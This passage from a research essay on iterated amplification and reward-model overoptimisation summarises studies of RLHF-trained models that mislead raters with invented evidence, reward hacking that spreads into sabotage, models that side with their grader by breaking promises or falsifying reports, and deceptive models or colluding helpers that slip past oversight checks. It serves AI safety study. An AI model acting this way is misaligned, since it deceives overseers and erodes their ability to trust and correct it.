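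Larger proxies had a smaller b, so developers could push them further. Proxies that learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the model under training mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is some evidence against the expectation that a stronger model would fool the same proxy sooner, though the researchers tried only two sizes and thought their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

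Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It raised the proxy's score at each divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can keep a model from diverging too far, but the developer still has to know where to set the limit.

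The problem also arises without a separate reward model. Some methods train the model directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula used for reinforcement learning to them, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve.

### How much data a given push requires

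Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N sampling reached with each proxy, for N up to 8,192.

The peak grew roughly with the square root of the log of the number of comparisons, M. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, this curve and one that grows with log M fit the data about equally well, but the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The pattern also held, a little less neatly, when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

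A simple model explains why data helps so slowly. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one question. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain cannot exceed

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 log 2pM) standard deviations above average. The formula also suggests how far to push. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and anything beyond that mostly follows the proxy's mistakes.

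The curve's shape is well established for AI judges and the proxies that copy them. It is less clear where the curve peaks for a human overseer, because Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences and tests that train a model to future work. Both experiments also treat the gold judge as infallible. If that judge accepted invented cost figures, a proxy with more data would learn to accept them too, and the gold score would never fall.

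### When a small divergence is not safe

The bell curve in that proof makes extreme ratings very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where they are more common. It treats the reward as the true value plus the judge's error, and calls the error "heavy-tailed" if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. It proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet have no more true value than that model.

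Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². One answer in 10,000 then has an error above 100, and such errors average 200. A model that gives these answers one time in 100 gains about 2 points of reward at a divergence of 0.036. Errors above 10,000 occur in one answer in 100 million and average 20,000. A model that gives those answers one time in 10,000 also gains about 2 points, but at a divergence of only 0.0008. If the errors followed a bell curve, a divergence of 0.0008 could raise the reward by at most 0.04 standard deviations.

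Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, that weakening the penalty raises true value indefinitely if errors and true values are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit. The transit example shows why independence matters. Its ratings never exceed 1, so no error is extreme, but the one large error is in the rating of the worthless recommendation. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

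Tests of a reward model called Starling showed no sign of heavy tails. Its scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly like a bell curve. A search for strings of text that Starling would overrate also found none that would raise the average reward much. The best one was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

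A developer can rule this failure out by capping the reward, which happens automatically when an overseer gives marks out of 10. A reward model that learns from comparisons has no such cap. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that its error can grow without limit even when it predicts every comparison as well as possible, because comparisons record which answer is better but not by how much. They suggest also collecting judgements of how large the difference is.

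### Raters who approve more wrong answers

In the experiments with gold judges, only the copy could be wrong. People make mistakes of their own, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what training does to them. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of training on approval. One model answered questions about passages of some 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Another wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and could run their own tests on the programs. The researchers knew the correct results and compared the raters' verdicts before and after training:

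| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, human ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training hardly made the models' answers more correct. In the second row, raters who only had to pick one of two answers ended up doing worse than chance. They also became more confident in wrong answers, but their stated confidence is only a rough guide because the payment scheme discouraged them from admitting they were unsure.

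Nobody designed the rewards to encourage deception. The reading model learned to quote selectively and make up supporting evidence. The programming model learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests raters tend to write but failed others. Wen and colleagues then tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance here.

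These raters worked alone under a time limit, so they are closer to the overseer in the first round of amplification than to one with helpers. A copy of the model could check every quotation against the passage in seconds, but it might not report a false one if training has rewarded the same model for fooling people with such quotations. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters each. Today's models are far better at both writing persuasively and checking, and the study doesn't show which ability improves faster.

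### Voting among copies

With amplification, the overseer can easily get second opinions by putting the same question to several copies. Christiano calls combining many unreliable copies into a more reliable whole "reliability amplification". It deals with random mistakes rather than deliberate attacks, which are the focus of security amplification.

Suppose each of three copies judges whether a cost figure is sound, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is wrong if exactly two copies err or if all three do:

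3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

A majority vote among three copies reduces the error from 10% to 2.8%. A majority of three such votes, using nine copies, reduces it to 0.23%, and one more level reduces it to 0.0016%.

Now suppose that some figures fool every copy at once. Each copy is still wrong 10% of the time, but only part of that error is independent:

| Error that all copies share | One copy | Three copies | 27 copies in three levels |
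|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.8% | 0.0016% |
| 2 points | 10% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 points | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All 10 points | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding more copies cannot push the error below the part they share. Shared errors also make agreement less reassuring. A unanimous verdict is wrong 0.14% of the time when errors are independent, but 2.6% of the time when 2 percentage points of error are shared. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that reward models used as a group often descend from one base model, which can give them similar errors, and copies of a single model are more alike still. The overseer can make the copies' errors less similar by asking each a different question, such as where the figure came from or what another city paid, but this helps only where the copies know enough to notice the conflict. Training on approval then makes the remaining shared errors more common,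 because it rewards the same kind of wrong answer every time.

Voting also has to remove errors as fast as distillation adds them, since distillation never copies the overseer perfectly. If errors are independent, each round takes a majority vote of three, and distillation then adds one percentage point of error, the error rate settles at about 1%. If distillation instead adds more than about 9.6 points per round, errors accumulate until the majority is usually wrong.

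### Fresh feedback in every round

Each round of amplification also brings new judgements of the new model's answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might do for ordinary training on human feedback. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh gold labels before each stage, the gain becomes

d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The improvement over a single stage is b·d·log k. At the best distance, the peak would be k times as high, so each new stage would add as much as the first. The calculation assumes that a and b never change and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once k was large enough. It also relies on a fixed gold judge. New labels can correct a proxy that no longer matches the overseer's judgments, but not an overseer who is consistently wrong.

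Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested repeated feedback on a model whose own answers skew the comparisons. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a request contained the words "can you", it gave either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a bad answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and the researchers paired the best with the worst for training. In 41% of pairs only the best answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the worst did. A survey of 20 people produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

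When two answers were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one that didn't mention "AI". But its comparisons didn't record why an answer won, and the better answers tended to contain the word, so the reward model learned to favour both quality and the word. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers that mentioned "AI" had risen from 19% to 100%. The same method, using best-of-N sampling, also amplified brand promotion, political propaganda and expressions of self-preservation.

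Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds. In each, they collected comparisons of answers from the best model so far, added them to the old ones, trained a new reward model and restarted reinforcement learning from the initial model. Use of the word "AI" rose quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. By then, both answers mentioned "AI" in 65% of the pairs, up from 3%, and such pairs don't train a reward model to favour the word. Quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because it was so closely linked to use of the word.

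Other remedies had the same trade-off. One averaged the parameters of several reward models, and the resulting model scored the answer with the word higher in 96.8% of closely matched pairs, compared with 76.9% for a single reward model. This is as expected from the voting example, because all the reward models had learned from the same skewed comparisons.

Of the three 2026 studies of repeated training discussed here, this one is closest to amplification with a dominant approval weight, because each model's answers shape the judge of the next. But GPT-4.1 did the ranking throughout, whereas in amplification the model with the skewed answers would also advise the overseer. The researchers built in the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces one. Even when the answers with the word were only slightly better, choosing the best of sixteen tripled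 the word's share, from 11% to 33%.

### Copying again and again

Repeated rounds of imitation behave differently. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. "Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further. A language model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

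When every cycle retrained the initial model on chat answers, the trait usually faded or stayed level. With enough examples, it could persist for 20 cycles without growing. Superstitious optimism grew in one set-up that began with 24 examples, but none of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced the growth. Starting with 26 examples made it fade almost to nothing. When the models learned from free-standing documents instead, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. In the clearest cases, the writing also became incoherent, sometimes turning into rows of lucky emojis.

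Training on preferences was the exception. When each cycle continued from the previous model and taught it to prefer that model's answers to the initial model's, traits grew reliably across many settings. The answers stayed fairly coherent, though the sentences became very short. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly stopped the growth. In the one configuration where a trait still grew, it levelled off after the second cycle.

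The chat experiments resemble the distillation half of iterated amplification, in that each model starts fresh and is trained with an imitation loss. They suggest that copying alone is unlikely to make a small bias keep growing from one model to the next, at least at the modest scale Roe and colleagues could test. But they leave out the amplification half, since nobody improved, checked or chose between the answers before the next model copied them. In the earlier example of an overseer who picked the best of ten recommendations, the overseer's selection caused the damage that copying merely passed on.

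The preference experiments are further from amplification, because they always favoured the newer model and no overseer judged quality. They do suggest that a developer who trains on approval can reduce the risk by restarting from an early model in every round instead of continuing from the last one. Wu and colleagues partly did this when they trained models to summarise books.

### A model that rewards itself

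Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove guarantees for a loop with no outside judge at all. The reward for an answer is the log of the probability that the current model already gives it, and a KL penalty keeps the next model near the current one. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum under a penalty β makes the new probabilities proportional to

q^(1 + 1/β),

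where q is the current probability. Each ideal round therefore makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer.

The main theorem limits how often the final model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)],

for T rounds with n samples in each. The number κ₀ is large if the starting model is unsure of its favourite answers. Its influence shrinks quickly. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.1, every extra round divides the second term by about 5.7. A single round has no such protection, and Fu and colleagues prove that it can fail often when the starting model spreads its probability over about as many answers as there are samples.

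The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The model must be able to represent the ideal result of each update, and two quantities, c and γ, must stay above zero in every round. c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its most likely answer to any question, and γ is the smallest gap in log probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. Because c and γ must stay above zero throughout, the theorem partly assumes the stability it helps to explain.

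The theorem does not involve correctness. Suppose a model gives the worthless transit recommendation 50% of the time, the sound one 30% and the better one 20%. With β = 1, each round squares these probabilities and rescales them, so after three rounds the worthless recommendation has a share of 98%. This meets the theorem's criterion for success, because the model has become confident in the answer it already gave most often. If the worthless and sound recommendations had swapped starting probabilities, the sound one would have reached 98% instead.

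This loop is more like the versions of amplification that remove the person, such as Deep Cogito's, than the human-led version, though Deep Cogito's method also tries to improve each answer before the model learns from it. An overseer who asks where the cost figure came from adds information that the model's confidence can't provide.

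## Whether the weights decide what the model is trying to do

Experiments on imitation and approval mostly measure what models do, so sceptics can accept all the results and still doubt that the weights decide what a model is trying to do. The weights determine which answers training rewards, but models with very different aims can give the same answers.

If two models assign the same probabilities to every answer to every training question, they have the same imitation loss, average approval and expected task reward. No choice of weights can therefore give one model a better weighted total than the other.

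In the transit case, one model might recommend buses because it has compared the plans. A reward-seeking model might recommend them because it expects the overseer to rate buses highly. A deceptive model with an unrelated goal might recommend them so that developers won't retrain it. If the overseer's ratings are sound, all three can score perfectly whatever the weights. Testing on more varied cities would expose the earlier model that always favours the cheaper plan, but the reward-seeking and deceptive models would still pass. They might act differently only when the overseer was mistaken or they believed nobody was checking.

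### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, compares training an AI with evolution. Natural selection optimised people for spreading their genes, but they ended up with hundreds of smaller goals and no explicit goal of spreading genes. He expects something similar whenever training optimises a system hard enough to make it generally intelligent. A commenter quotes this comparison in the discussion below his *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies to each of Yudkowsky's objections.

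Christiano answered that evolution made no effort to prevent this, so the comparison shows that the problem exists but not how hard it is to solve. Developers can train a model on situations where the intended goal and its likely substitutes call for different actions, or where nobody seems to be watching. They can also use an overseer nearly as capable as the model. He compared the task to breeding a creature for docility, which he thought was much easier than breeding it to care about one complicated thing.

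Yudkowsky had a more specific objection to rewards, which he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. A developer can easily test whether a program solves Rubik's Cubes, but it is much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Rewarding solved cubes does not penalize the hidden signals, however much weight that reward gets in training.

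Perfect imitation of a trusted person would avoid this problem, because the model's output would have exactly the properties of the person's. Yudkowsky considered this the most interesting idea in amplification, but he doubted that it would hold if the imitation were imperfect. A copy of Christiano that differed only in being five IQ points lower would probably be safe, but one that merely passed for human would offer no protection against anything a human judge can't detect. The developer can't tell from a low imitation loss which kind of copy training has produced. By the bound given earlier, a loss within 0.01 of the minimum limits invented figures to about 1% of answers, but a deceptive model could choose which answers contain them.

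He also argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, building a Go program that a scholar can't tell from the master Shusaku is harder than building one that beats him. Developers would therefore need a very powerful and untrusted system before they could begin. This argument looks weaker than it did in 2018, because language models have since become good at imitating people without first becoming superintelligent, though their remaining errors may still be harmful.

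Yudkowsky raised another objection, about the group of people that amplification simulates. He imagined copies of a person who each work for one day and, starting with only arithmetic, together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. If none of them understands the method, their good intentions can't control how the group uses it.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning parts can form a harmful whole, but argued that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing any, and repeat. Imperfect copies would then make plenty of mistakes without aiming at anything harmful. When a commenter objected that such pressure always exists, Christiano listed several possible sources, including people's deliberate searches, ideas that spread from person to person,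 and harmful planning that sometimes arises in an individual. None of these is a term in the loss, so changing the weights does not directly remove them.

Christiano had never relied on perfect imitation, which he also thought implausible. He wanted a smarter overseer with insight into the model's reasoning, which might come from the model sharing parameters with another that explains its actions. He also wanted ways to find the situations where a model is most likely to behave badly. If Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible, Christiano wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

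### Checks by the amplified overseer

Hubinger builds both of Christiano's requirements into his versions of amplification. In "intermittent oversight", Amp(M) inspects the model whenever developers update the copy that M is learning to imitate. The human and the model's earlier version use adversarial attacks and transparency tools to look for deception or other catastrophic behaviour. If they find any, developers can fix the problem or try another approach.

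The overseer is always at least as strong as the systems M has learned to imitate. But M can become stronger than those systems by compressing what they do, and hiding deception may be easier than detecting it. The check could also be too hard to pass if training produces models that nobody can interpret.

"Relaxed adversarial training" makes the inspection part of the loss. Training minimises

L_imitation + κ·C,

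where C is the overseer's estimate of the probability that M will behave catastrophically, and κ is the weight on it. Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input that makes the model misbehave. The relaxed version lets the overseer consider situations it can describe but not stage, such as M controlling the transit budget after all outside audits have ended.

The penalty can push M away from deception throughout training, whereas an occasional inspection may come after M has learned to hide it. If a model can imitate HCH perfectly and convince the overseer that it is safe, the penalty doesn't change the optimum described in the case for imitation. The weight κ then affects only which imperfect model results from training.

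Hubinger warns that M might instead learn to pass the inspection without becoming safe. Suppose the real risk is r and the overseer detects a fraction d of it, so the penalty is κ·r·d. Making M ten times safer lowers the penalty as much as making its risk ten times harder to detect. A larger κ rewards both changes more strongly.

That is a reason to keep some checks out of the loss. Suppose a tenth of the models that training could produce are deceptive, and a check catches 80% of those and never rejects an honest model. If developers discard every model that fails, a model that passes has a 2.2% chance of being deceptive. If they instead train on the check until every deceptive model can pass it, the chance stays at 10%. If that training made every deceptive model honest, the chance would fall to zero, but the check couldn't distinguish this outcome from the previous one because every model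 would pass in both.

The overseer could make inspection easier by checking for a simpler property that rules out deception. Hubinger suggests myopia, here meaning that M chooses answers by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, and not by their consequences. A model that chooses this way has no reason to deceive. Short-sighted training doesn't guarantee myopic thinking, as Ngo and Shah agreed, so the overseer would have to look inside the model to verify it.

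The choice of objectives affects how hard that is. According to Hubinger, even partly optimising a long-term task reward could push M strongly away from myopia. But if M earns the reward by helping a human act, it has to present information clearly, which might make it easier to oversee.

He also describes a way to keep long-term rewards away from the model that people will use. A separate agent earns the task reward, while M learns to imitate Amp(M) and to tell the human whatever helps predict the agent's actions. Developers then discard the agent and deploy only M. The agent could still do harm before they discard it, for instance by choosing actions that influence how M learns. Amp(M) therefore has to inspect both the agent and M.

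### When the checker is almost a copy

A commenter on the proposals pointed out that the model, M, and the overseer's helper could fail together. Suppose M suddenly realises that its goals differ from the human's and decides to hide this. The human asks the helper, which is the previous version of M, to investigate. While examining M's reasoning, the helper comes to the same realisation and also decides to hide it.

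Hubinger replied that M is already unsafe if it will turn deceptive once it understands its situation, so the overseer has to catch that tendency in advance. He agreed that this could be quite difficult, and again proposed verifying myopia.

His reply addresses the logic of the objection but depends on inspection tools that work, and the detector that Wen and colleagues tried on their approval-trained model failed. Christiano's plan to keep the overseer close to the model in ability makes it harder for the model to outwit the overseer. But if the overseer's helper is an earlier version of the model, the small gap also makes the helper and the model more likely to share the same flaw. A helper with different training would reduce that risk, though it might understand the model less well.

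### Hacking that spreads

Rewards needn't determine a model's aims, as the sceptics argue, but they can still influence them. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack the reward. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, neither of which it had been trained to do.

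*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the explanation that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a separate target from doing the task. A grader is any process that scores a model's output. If that explanation is right, a faulty task reward can do harm well beyond the task, and a developer who measures only the tests the model exploited will underestimate the harm of giving that reward more weight.

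Further approval training on ordinary chats made Anthropic's model behave well in chats, but problems remained when it worked as an agent. "Inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, reduced the spread of bad behaviour even though the model still learned to hack. This is direct evidence that the weights don't determine everything, because the same behaviour can earn the same reward but generalise differently depending on what the model has been told about it. Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

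### A model that sides with its grader

Researchers can't identify a reward-seeking model from its answers when the grader rewards the answers the developers want. Asking the model to choose between the grader and the developers doesn't work well either, because it may recognise the question as a test. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, instead changed what models believed.

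One experiment trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and that users prefer double ones. The other learned the reverse. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them. If the copies then used different quotation marks, the difference showed whose preference they followed.

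The test had to describe opposing preferences. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models often assumed that the others agreed. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership wanted it too. When the descriptions gave opposing preferences, the method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

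The researchers applied this method to four stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority. The increase was clearest on short programming tasks and a test about keeping promises, and less certain on two other main tests.

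In the promise test, the model tells a supervisor that it won't use a restricted file-editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting honesty and the other wanting the task completed:

| Stage of training | Broke promise when grader wanted completion | Broke promise when grader wanted honesty | Ratio of the odds |
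|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

In one example, the late model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, made the promise and broke it. The gap was also much larger at the late stage in a second evaluation, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

For a developer choosing weights, the 9% is as important as the 87%, because it suggests that rewarding honesty more heavily would make this model behave honestly wherever it expected the grader to check. The developer would see the improvement in training, but it wouldn't show them how the model would behave under a grader that rewarded something else.

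Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On a neutral question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits. Rewarding cheating can therefore make a model more responsive to its grader on matters unrelated to cheating.

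It is unclear how general the trend is. The o3 results come from one run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have affected the models in other ways. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, but Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could also come from poorly chosen documents or training settings.

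### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Developers usually deal with a model's bad habit by varying the training more, so that the habit is no longer rewarded. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, suggests that this variety can have a drawback. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

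*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Enough variety lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate after training, even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a different useful habit for each environment and tries it in 10% of attempts there, but tries reward-seeking reasoning in 0.01% of attempts in every environment. With one environment, training reinforces the habit 1,000 times as often as reward-seeking. With 1,000 equally common environments, each habit is used in only one of them, so training reinforces reward-seeking as often as any single habit. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would take 10,000 environments to reach that point.

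Trying to do what the overseer wants also works in every environment, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Reward-seeking gains its advantage from the grader's mistakes. Suppose the grader misjudges 2% of tasks, and a reward-seeking strategy earns one extra point on each of those. Its average advantage is 0.02 points per task. If the model uses the same mix of strategies on every task, the formula for a KL penalty with weight β multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by exp(0.02/β). With a grader that never made a mistake, this factor would be exactly 1 at any β. If the odds start at one in a thousand, reward-seeking accounts for more than half of attempts when β falls below about 0.003, but still less than 1% at β = 0.01.

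The weights can influence a model's aims wherever different aims earn different rewards. A heavier KL penalty limits the effect of the grader's mistakes, while a more accurate grader makes fewer of them. The prediction about task variety gives a possible reason to train separate experts, as several developers already do, because each expert sees a narrower range of tasks. None of these studies tests whether training separate experts reduces reward-seeking, or whether reward-seeking returns when the experts are distilled into a single model.

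### The habits a model starts with

A model can only earn rewards for things it tries. A reward for something it does once in 10,000 attempts needs roughly a thousand times the weight to have the same initial effect as a reward for something it does once in ten. The research group Geodesic therefore focuses on the model before heavy reinforcement learning. Its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which early differences grow.

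Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 30% of attempts, cheats successfully in 10% and fails in the rest. Both successful strategies earn the same reward. The ideal optimum under a KL penalty would keep their ratio at three to one. But in ordinary training, the honest strategy gets three times as many updates at first, so its lead grows. If the starting percentages were reversed, training with the same reward would favour cheating.

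Farquhar and colleagues came across the influence of a model's starting habits by accident. In one of their MONA experiments, they reversed the sign of a reward term, so training encouraged a behavior they meant to discourage. The resulting model behaved almost exactly as before. They suspect that earlier safety training had already made the model so reluctant to behave that way that the reward had little to reinforce.

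Imitation at the start of training can therefore affect the outcome even if its weight later falls to zero, because it makes some behaviours common and others very rare. Further training can sometimes remove these starting habits, as when MONA trained small networks to stop blocking a camera. But the reward in that case consistently favoured a different action, while training has nothing to correct in a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts its grader.
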